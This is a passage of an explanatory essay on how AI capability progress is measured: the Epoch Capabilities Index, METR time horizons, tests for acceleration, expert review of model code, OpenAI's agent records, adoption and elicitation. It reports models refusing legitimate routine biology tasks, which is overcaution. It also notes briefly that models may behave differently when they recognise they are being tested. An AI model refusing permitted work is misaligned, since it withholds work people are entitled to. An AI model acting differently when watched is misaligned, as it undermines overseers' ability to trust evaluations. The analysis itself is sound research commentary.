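*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number of benchmarks as 41. Models that took several tests link those tests. If one model took an old test and a later one, and another model took that later test and a new one, the method can estimate how much harder the new test is than the old one. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

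Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slope:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

If the best models gain 15 ECI points a year, they will take more than two years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code, but only about ten months on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would mistake this steady progress for a sudden breakthrough. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the difference between such tests as a trade-off. Questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of ability, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range less precisely.

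How much each gain counts depends on the assumed curve. On a logistic curve, the rise from 73% to 88% and the rise from 88% to 95% count equally. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the second rise counts about half as much. Both versions predicted unseen scores about equally well, so the scores can't be used to tell which curve is right. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range, so the choice matters most for scores near the top or bottom.

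A larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Replacing each model's capability *C* with e^*C* and redrawing every benchmark's curve to match would leave the predicted scores unchanged, but it would turn a straight trend in capability into an exponential one. Only the assumption about the curves' shape rules this out.

ECI points still have a definite meaning if the curves fit. A ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight, whatever its starting level. Epoch AI goes further and describes the scale as linear. In theory, it says, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope means faster progress. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI.

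### Straight on one chart, exponential on another

Critics of such readings argue that no current measure rises by equal amounts for equal gains in ability. ECI and the time horizon support their case, because the same models seem to improve at a constant rate on the first and at an accelerating rate on the second. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, the same progress that raised ECI by a steady 15 points a year would make the time horizon grow about eightfold each year.

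Treating time horizons in hours as a direct measure of ability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of just under 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, this single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade was about 1.3, compared with nearly 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

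Time horizons may be growing exponentially because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A fluent reader of Russian may finish a page in two minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary needs a whole working day. Few people would call the fluent reader 240 times more able. If tasks in general work like this, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons. But a firm that pays for work by the hour may still have good reason to care about how many hours a task takes.

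Other measures have similar limits:

| Measure | What equal steps mean | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The same number of extra tasks solved | Whether those tasks were equally hard |
| Rating from head-to-head votes | The same change in the odds of winning | How much better the winning answers are |
| ECI | The same change in the odds of success on a given test, if the curves fit | How those odds relate to ability in general |
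| Error in predicting text | The same reduction in error | How much more useful the model becomes |
| Time horizon in hours | The same increase in task length | Whether an extra hour is as big a gain for a strong model as for a weak one |

Ho and colleagues note that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On their scale, the later step was larger, at about 1.0 unit compared with 0.6. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step feel smaller, but also that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Without an agreed scale, neither people's impressions nor the index is enough to establish which step was bigger.

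This criticism weakens claims that ability itself is growing twice as fast. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that models' odds of success on a stated set of tests are rising twice as fast.

### What remains without a scale

A ranking can show that this year's models are better than last year's, but not whether the improvement was larger than the previous year's, because it doesn't show how much better one model is than another.

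Counting how often a new model takes first place is not a reliable way to judge whether progress is speeding up, because the count ignores the size of each gain. A company that splits one big upgrade into five small ones sets five records instead of one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a table of ECI scores in which 17 models set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, six in the first 28 months and 11 in the next 20. Records came more often in the second period, but one of them was set by GPT-5 Pro, which beat GPT-5 by a third of a point.

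Rankings can show which of two developers progressed faster when both covered the same range of capability. OpenAI took 21 months to get from GPT-4 to o1. DeepSeek took about 17 months to get from V2, which ranks just below GPT-4, to V3.2-Exp, which ranks above o1. DeepSeek was therefore faster over that range on any scale that keeps the models in this order. But DeepSeek was following, which is easier than leading, so this does not show that progress at the frontier sped up.

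Dates are more useful. The day on which a model first passes a fixed threshold does not depend on how anyone spaces the scale. The same page lists METR's time horizons from its original task suite, which give these intervals between one doubling and the next, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023:

| Thresholds, in minutes of human time | Months from each threshold to the next |
|---|---|
| 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 8, 7, 6, 4, 4, 4 |
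| 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 15, 3, 5, 2, 7 |

The first row looks like smooth acceleration and the second is erratic, although both come from the same models. One reason for the difference is that a GPT-4 version from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, which passes a threshold of 8 minutes but not one of 10. Later doublings came faster on average in both rows, so that finding does not depend on the exact thresholds, but it still relies on treating each doubling as an equal step and on horizon estimates with wide margins of error.

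Dates are most useful for claims about particular tasks. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in only 14 months, but one interval cannot show that progress is getting faster. Showing that would require a list of comparable tasks, chosen in advance, with the date a model first completed each.

### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's first analysis fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores. The best fit changed slope in April 2024, from 8.3 ECI points a year to 15.5. With so few records, the estimate is imprecise. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two-line model beat a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion.

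Ho and colleagues had found a similar change with their own version of the index, in which the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one. That was just under the ratio of 2 they required to call a change an acceleration. They also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a reader starts with even odds that progress has accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm should raise the reader's confidence only to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such alarms as a reason to investigate further.

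Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding test. It uses four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. On a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time counts as steady progress, so only a shrinking doubling time counts as acceleration.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. These included a single straight line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models. The rest could steepen continuously. The most extreme of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

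A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the study used cross-validation. For ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error on data not used to fit it.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. These lines showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. Such a jump may also explain why the earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. It used two connected lines, which cannot jump and so have to bend early to reach the higher scores.

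The study supports the claim that progress has sped up, but several of the other curves predicted almost as well, so it cannot determine the exact growth rate or whether progress is still speeding up. If progress sped up once and then continued at a constant faster rate, forecasts should predict about as much progress next year as this year, and more if it is still speeding up.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change in pace.

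Epoch AI warns that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The three results are also not fully independent, because ECI includes several of the mathematics benchmarks.

### Where the trend line starts

Whoever draws a trend line has to choose its first year, and the choice can change a forecast more than any other. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same series. The last two columns carry each of them forward two years:

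| First year included | Doubling time | Growth over two years | What a 12-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | About 13 times | 4 working weeks |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | About 48 times | 14 working weeks |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | About 300 times | 90 working weeks |

ECI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.55 units a year with data from 2023 onwards, but 0.42 when they included earlier models.

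The best reason to start a trend line later is evidence from outside the chart that something changed. Reasoning models were a new way of building AI systems, so a line that starts in 2019 averages two different periods and may not describe either well. The case for an early start is stronger if the recent pace depends on something that cannot last, such as a rapid rise in spending on computing power.

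A short series also gives one-off events more weight. Suppose models improve by 8 points a year, with one extra jump of 6 points halfway through a two-year period. A straight line fitted to the two years would show about 12.5 points a year, although the pace was 8 before and after the jump. Separate lines for the periods before and after the jump, like those in Epoch AI's study, avoid this mistake but need enough models in each period.

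A starting date can also be judged by how well it would have predicted later progress. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to data from 2023 to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and a line that included earlier models would have underestimated it more. This favours the later start, but it is a single case, and they deliberately chose a cut-off just before reasoning models arrived. Forecasters with no strong reason to prefer one starting date should report results for several. Anyone who quotes only the 88.6-day figure should justify starting in 2024.

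### How new releases and new tests can imitate acceleration

More frequent releases can make progress look faster even if the underlying pace is constant, because they add records to the chart and give busy periods more weight in the fitted line. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a line between successive records and using a value for every day, so that ten small releases counted no more than one large one over the same period. Its main conclusions still held with this method.

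That check doesn't account for changes in the delay before release. Suppose developers used to release models nine months after finishing them, then cut that delay to three months over one year. The public would see 18 months of progress in 12, an apparent speed-up of 50% that would end once the delay stopped shrinking. A growing delay would make progress look slower than it is.

New tests can have a similar effect because designers usually aim benchmarks at what current models can almost do. More than half of the benchmarks in the paper by Ho and colleagues date from 2024 or later. Many of the older ones test common sense, reading or general knowledge, while the newer ones include FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics and coding. If the index began to rely more on those skills just as models improved at them, part of the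 acceleration could come from the change in tests.

It is hard to tell from a single number whether progress is speeding up. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and finds that models' levels differ greatly among them. Models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning but still trail human experts on "fluid intelligence". An index that gave more weight over time to the faster-improving abilities would rise faster even if no ability were improving faster than before.

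Nobody has established how much of the 2024 acceleration comes from such changes. Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random sets of benchmarks and still found a median rate of 0.54 units a year, so the overall rate does not depend on a few tests. But random removal would not correct a shift that affected most of the new tests. The researchers also found that models scored higher on benchmarks whose results developers had advertised than on other benchmarks. The gap was equivalent to two or three months of progress, and chance could explain it.

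Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the time-horizon chart overstates progress between GPT-4 and o1. This distortion probably hides some of the acceleration, because it makes the later change of pace look smaller.

Running old models on new tests, and new models on old tests they have not saturated, would help to distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the tests. If progress speeds up on a fixed set of tasks, changes in the tests cannot explain the speedup.

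## Checking whether tested ability carries over into use

Models can improve quickly on a fixed set of tasks and still change little for the people who use them. The invented company's new model might solve 370 of its 500 coding tasks while the programmers who buy it finish no more software than before. Several things have to go right between a test score and a finished product:

1. The model passes the test.
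2. An expert who examines the work accepts it.
3. The model succeeds often enough for people to leave it unattended.
4. People can get the model, and they use it.
5. Those people produce more or better finished work.

Passing the test is demonstrated capability. Deployed capability also requires expert acceptance, reliability and availability.

### Whether experts accept the work

Researchers can measure how often work that passes a test falls short of an expert's standards by having an automatic grader and a person judge the same work. METR did this on a small scale in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's code for 18 fairly large programming tasks. None of the code that passed the tests was ready to use in the project it was written for.

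In March, METR (2026) ran a larger comparison. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' code was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

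Without the correction for human code, the gap is 35 points. The correction matters a great deal, but it is imprecise because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial anywhere in that range.

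The maintainers rejected some of the code for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejections were more serious, because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else. The maintainers also found GPT-5's code quality much weaker than the Anthropic models', so expert review can change how models compare as well as lower their scores.

The evidence about the rate of improvement is weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automatic scores.

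METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and could not revise its code after review, whereas human developers usually can. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24 points should not be subtracted from a current model's score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

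Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that satisfied such authors half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. The authors had also worked on the same questions, which made them well informed but possibly hard to please. The finding does agree with METR's November tests, in which METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

### How reliable is reliable enough

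A model has to be more reliable to be trusted with a long job than to produce one acceptable piece of work. If a job has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 95% of such jobs correctly, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

This assumes that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the job. But agents often notice a mistake and fix it, for example when their program will not run. If a model fixed four out of five of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 99%, and it would complete about 82% of the jobs. A score on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones unless the test also measures how often the model recovers from mistakes.

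How reliable a model needs to be depends on how long it takes the user to check its work. Suppose a task takes a user two hours and the model succeeds half the time. If she can check the result in 15 minutes, and does the failed tasks herself, she saves an average of 45 minutes per task. If checking takes 75 minutes, using the model adds an average of 15 minutes per task.

Checking a model's output is often harder at work than on a benchmark. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A mistake that nobody notices can do far more harm than the time saved is worth. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may therefore be very useful to someone who can check its work quickly and reliably, but unsuitable for sending payments.

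### OpenAI's records of real tasks

Records of what people ask agents to do at work include many of the difficulties that tests leave out. OpenAI has published two reports of such records from its own research staff, both with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). The first appeared in September and covers January to July. The second extends the record to October.

For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose. But OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, and if most of those were failures, the published rates are too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

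The November report gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months. In September, OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim and these results can both be true, because the claim describes what the system can do with direction, while the results measure how often it succeeds alone.

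The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
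| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

Because of this variation, a change in what people delegate can look like a change in ability. Suppose a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing code for running models. At the rates above, the agents would succeed 36% of the time. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52%, even though the agents had not improved at either kind of task.

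OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). But the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level work than before, which would instead lower the success rate if that work was harder. Comparing success rates for the same kind of work at both dates would help separate changes in the work from changes in the agents' ability.

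### Testing Naam's comparison

The technology writer Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses OpenAI's records and a similar chart from Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. Google's chart, published with Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google (roughly six hours). He also argues that the gap is growing.

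Naam estimated the longer figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons, at five points per doubling. The longest horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Mythos Preview is an older model, so a comparison with October's models might well give a larger gap, but any ratio above 15 depends on the extrapolation.

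The comparison also depends on whose time METR and OpenAI count. METR times contractors, whom its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are usually new to the code. OpenAI's September report refers only to the estimated time "a human" would take. If that human is a researcher who knows the code, the same task could take METR's contractors much longer.

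Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. A difference of that size would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2 and 7 times, and his 41-fold gap to between 2 and 8. Naam allows for a tenfold difference and rightly objects that his gaps are larger, but that adjustment would leave gaps of only three or four times. If OpenAI's estimates already refer to a typical skilled outsider, however, the whole gap remains.

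The tasks also differ, because METR's come with full instructions and an automatic check, while researchers sometimes give agents vague or impossible requests. Lower success on such requests matters when assessing real use, but people would fail some of them too. The records Naam uses include no success rate for human colleagues given the same requests. In METR's study of pull requests, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code that their projects had already adopted, so an 80% success rate may be harder to reach in real work than it sounds.

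Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He reports that the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. A rough calculation supports his conclusion about the level but not the one about growth.

The calculation draws METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for March, and another through the two for October. It places each range of task lengths at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, then finds the length at which 80% of tasks would succeed. In the second and third rows, it first removes a share of requests that no agent could have completed, assuming the share was the same at every length and date:

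| Share of requests that were impossible | 80% length in March | 80% length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One in ten | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| One in five | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

In every row, the October length is far below nine hours. But the doubling time falls from 19 months to 6 as the share of impossible requests rises. At 50% success, the same data imply a rise from 51 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes even with no requests removed, or a doubling about every five months. METR's chart has shown a doubling roughly every four months, so on these figures the gap may be widening only slowly.

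Four success rates are a weak basis for such estimates, especially when the estimates are for tasks that take minutes and the data are for tasks that take hours. Changes in what researchers delegated could also have affected all four rates. Naam's estimate may be better because he used more task lengths and looked at growth from June to October. It would be more convincing if it held at 50% success as well as at 80%, because a fixed share of bad requests has much less effect at 50%.

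A constant gap, like any constant error in task lengths, would push back forecast dates without stopping the trend. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam makes the same point about exponential growth, which is why his argument relies heavily on the gap widening.

Naam's largest comparison also mixes two kinds of task length. It sets the company records against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, whose task lengths are more than 100 times those in the records. But Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* used METR's definition of task length and warned that real tasks might differ considerably.

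In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Hanania cites Naam's article against people who extrapolate from METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's evidence is a good reason to be cautious about claims about what agents can do at work today.

### When the tested version is not the one on sale

A model's reliable performance on a test doesn't help customers who can't use the tested version. Developers often test a model before adding all its safeguards, partly to learn how dangerous it could be. They may then release a version that refuses some requests, or give full access only to selected organisations.

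OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra leads in cybersecurity, among other fields, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A score from the unrestricted model is evidence about what a trusted tester could do with it. An ordinary subscriber might score far lower on the same tasks, even for harmless work such as looking for weaknesses in her own company's website.

Running the same test on both versions would show how much the safeguards reduce the score. It might also show a gain, because the product can have better tools than the test provides, such as the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

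Safeguards can reduce a model's use, even inside the company that made it, without any drop in its ability. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required staff to run it in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that loss.

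Ordinary use also differs from the tested version in price. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. At the median rate, 22 working days would cost an outside customer more than $50,000 per person. A firm that spends a hundredth of that may not get OpenAI's success rates.

### Slow adoption is weak evidence of low ability

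Many firms do not use AI. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses that reported using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. The question's wording did not change, so it does not explain the rise.

The survey counts the firms that use AI but doesn't measure how much work they give it. A company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one whose programmers use agents all day. The share of firms using AI could rise slowly while use within some firms grows very fast, as it did at OpenAI, where agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October.

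A firm may hold back from using a capable model because it has confidential data, has not trained its staff, or does not know who would be liable for a mistake. Slow adoption therefore does not by itself confirm some sceptics' view that the models are less capable than they seem. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that a new record on METR's chart will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

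Slow adoption is weak evidence that models lack ability, because it is likely whether or not they are capable. Suppose adoption this slow is 90% likely if models are poor at most office work and 70% likely if they are good at it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that models are poor at this work should then raise that only to 56%.

Firms abandoning a model after trying it would be stronger evidence of limited ability than slow adoption, particularly if they stopped because it made too many mistakes. Fast adoption does not prove ability, since firms may buy a product because their competitors have. Surveys of use are most helpful for claims about effects on jobs or the economy, because those effects depend directly on how much people use the models.

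### From more code to more software

METR's 2025 developer trial showed that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that people will produce more when they use a model. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In the trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

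That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up published in February that more recent models speed developers up by a meaningful amount. But the same kind of trial had become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than METR measured.

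Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the others, so that it saves 25% overall. If developers left 60% of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 14%.

Many developers also run several agents at once. A task may take an agent two hours but occupy the developer for only ten minutes, while she also supervises other agents. Time per task is then a poor measure of how much she gets done in a day.

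Counting output avoids that problem, but a larger count may not mean more useful software. He and colleagues (July 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. Developers might have finished twice as much work, or some of the increase might come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Maintainers also have to review every request, so a doubling adds to their work whether or not the code is good.

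Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Programmers were doing much more coding for each version they released.

Such a difference can arise even if the model writes excellent code. Suppose writing code accounts for 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is planning, testing and talking to users. If AI made the coding 2.8 times as fast and left everything else unchanged, a team could make about 30% more releases. Poor code that needs more repair could produce the same figures. To tell which explanation is right, a reader would need to know how programmers spent their time as well as how many releases they made.

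The same problem affects claims that AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's researchers clearly value their agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents, or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. But the developers in METR's first trial were also convinced that AI had helped them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

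One possible measure of a laboratory's output is how quickly its models improve. iXBT reports that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small compared with an 11-fold rise in agents' working time. But most of that rise came after May, and work on a new model may take months to affect its scores, so the index may not yet reflect the increase.

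Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up more. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that research done with AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR had to redact much of its strongest evidence at Anthropic's request, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much was due to AI.

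*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track several indicators together, because none is reliable alone. These include trials that compare people with AI, how researchers divide their time, the number of researchers, and the share of spending that goes to equipment and computing. If a company's models improved faster while its computing power stayed the same and its researchers spent less time on each experiment, AI would be a more likely cause than if the company had also doubled its spending.

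## Checking whether the evidence understates ability

Most of the faults described so far, such as leaked answers, extra attempts and unusually tidy tasks, make models look better than they are. But some faults make models look worse, and these matter most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model is harmless or that AI can't do some kind of work.

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might have succeeded with different instructions, tools or limits. The invented company's new model failed 130 of its 500 tasks. It may have lacked the ability to do some of them, but on others it may have run out of budget, refused, or been marked wrong by a faulty grader. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

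### When the budget runs out

Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". A weak harness can make a model score below its ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Limiting how many tokens the model may use can also lower its score.

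In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

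McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and medicine. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarised the model's earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions. They then plotted the score against the tokens used so far. If that curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide some of the progress between generations.

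In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would turn a doubling time of five months into about three. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

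A larger budget does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget gave one model a negligible gain on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. AISI expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

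Some of the high-budget scores are also generous, because in one of their two conditions McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct and let it try again. For work that users cannot check so easily, such as medical advice, the condition without feedback is the better guide.

### Refusals that count as failures

Safeguards can make a capable model fail a test. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave 16 combinations of model and harness 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, even though the tasks were legitimate. These rates matter to a biologist choosing a tool, but they do not show that the models were unable to do the analyses.

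Refusals can distort the score in one subject while barely affecting the overall result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered whenever Claude Fable 5 refused. With this fallback, the score on GPQA-Diamond was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, that score fell to 55.56%, but its overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

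Neither GPQA-Diamond score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. Opus 4.8 supplied about two fifths of the correct answers behind the higher score, and the lower one counts every refusal as a wrong answer. Separate figures for correct, wrong and refused answers would be more informative. The lower score does show what a customer would get without the fallback. But anyone assessing how dangerous the model could be needs results from a version without the safeguards, because some users may find a way around them.

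### How to read "at least 16 hours"

Even a well-run test can understate a model's ability once the model reaches the test's ceiling. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

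The lower limit of 16 hours is the point where the suite stops being reliable, while the lower limit of 8.5 hours is the bottom of the range that allows for chance error. The result is therefore good evidence of a horizon above 8 hours and weaker evidence of one above 16 hours, and it is compatible with a horizon of 50 hours.

Five tasks are too few to narrow this down much. A model with a 60% chance of success on each would solve all five about 8% of the time, so even a perfect result would not prove high reliability. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already fragile for this reason. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

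A lower bound may be enough to support a claim about a model's level of ability. For instance, the Mythos Preview result is enough to reject the claim that no model can do tasks of several hours. Like other scores near a ceiling, it is much less useful for comparing models or judging the pace of progress.

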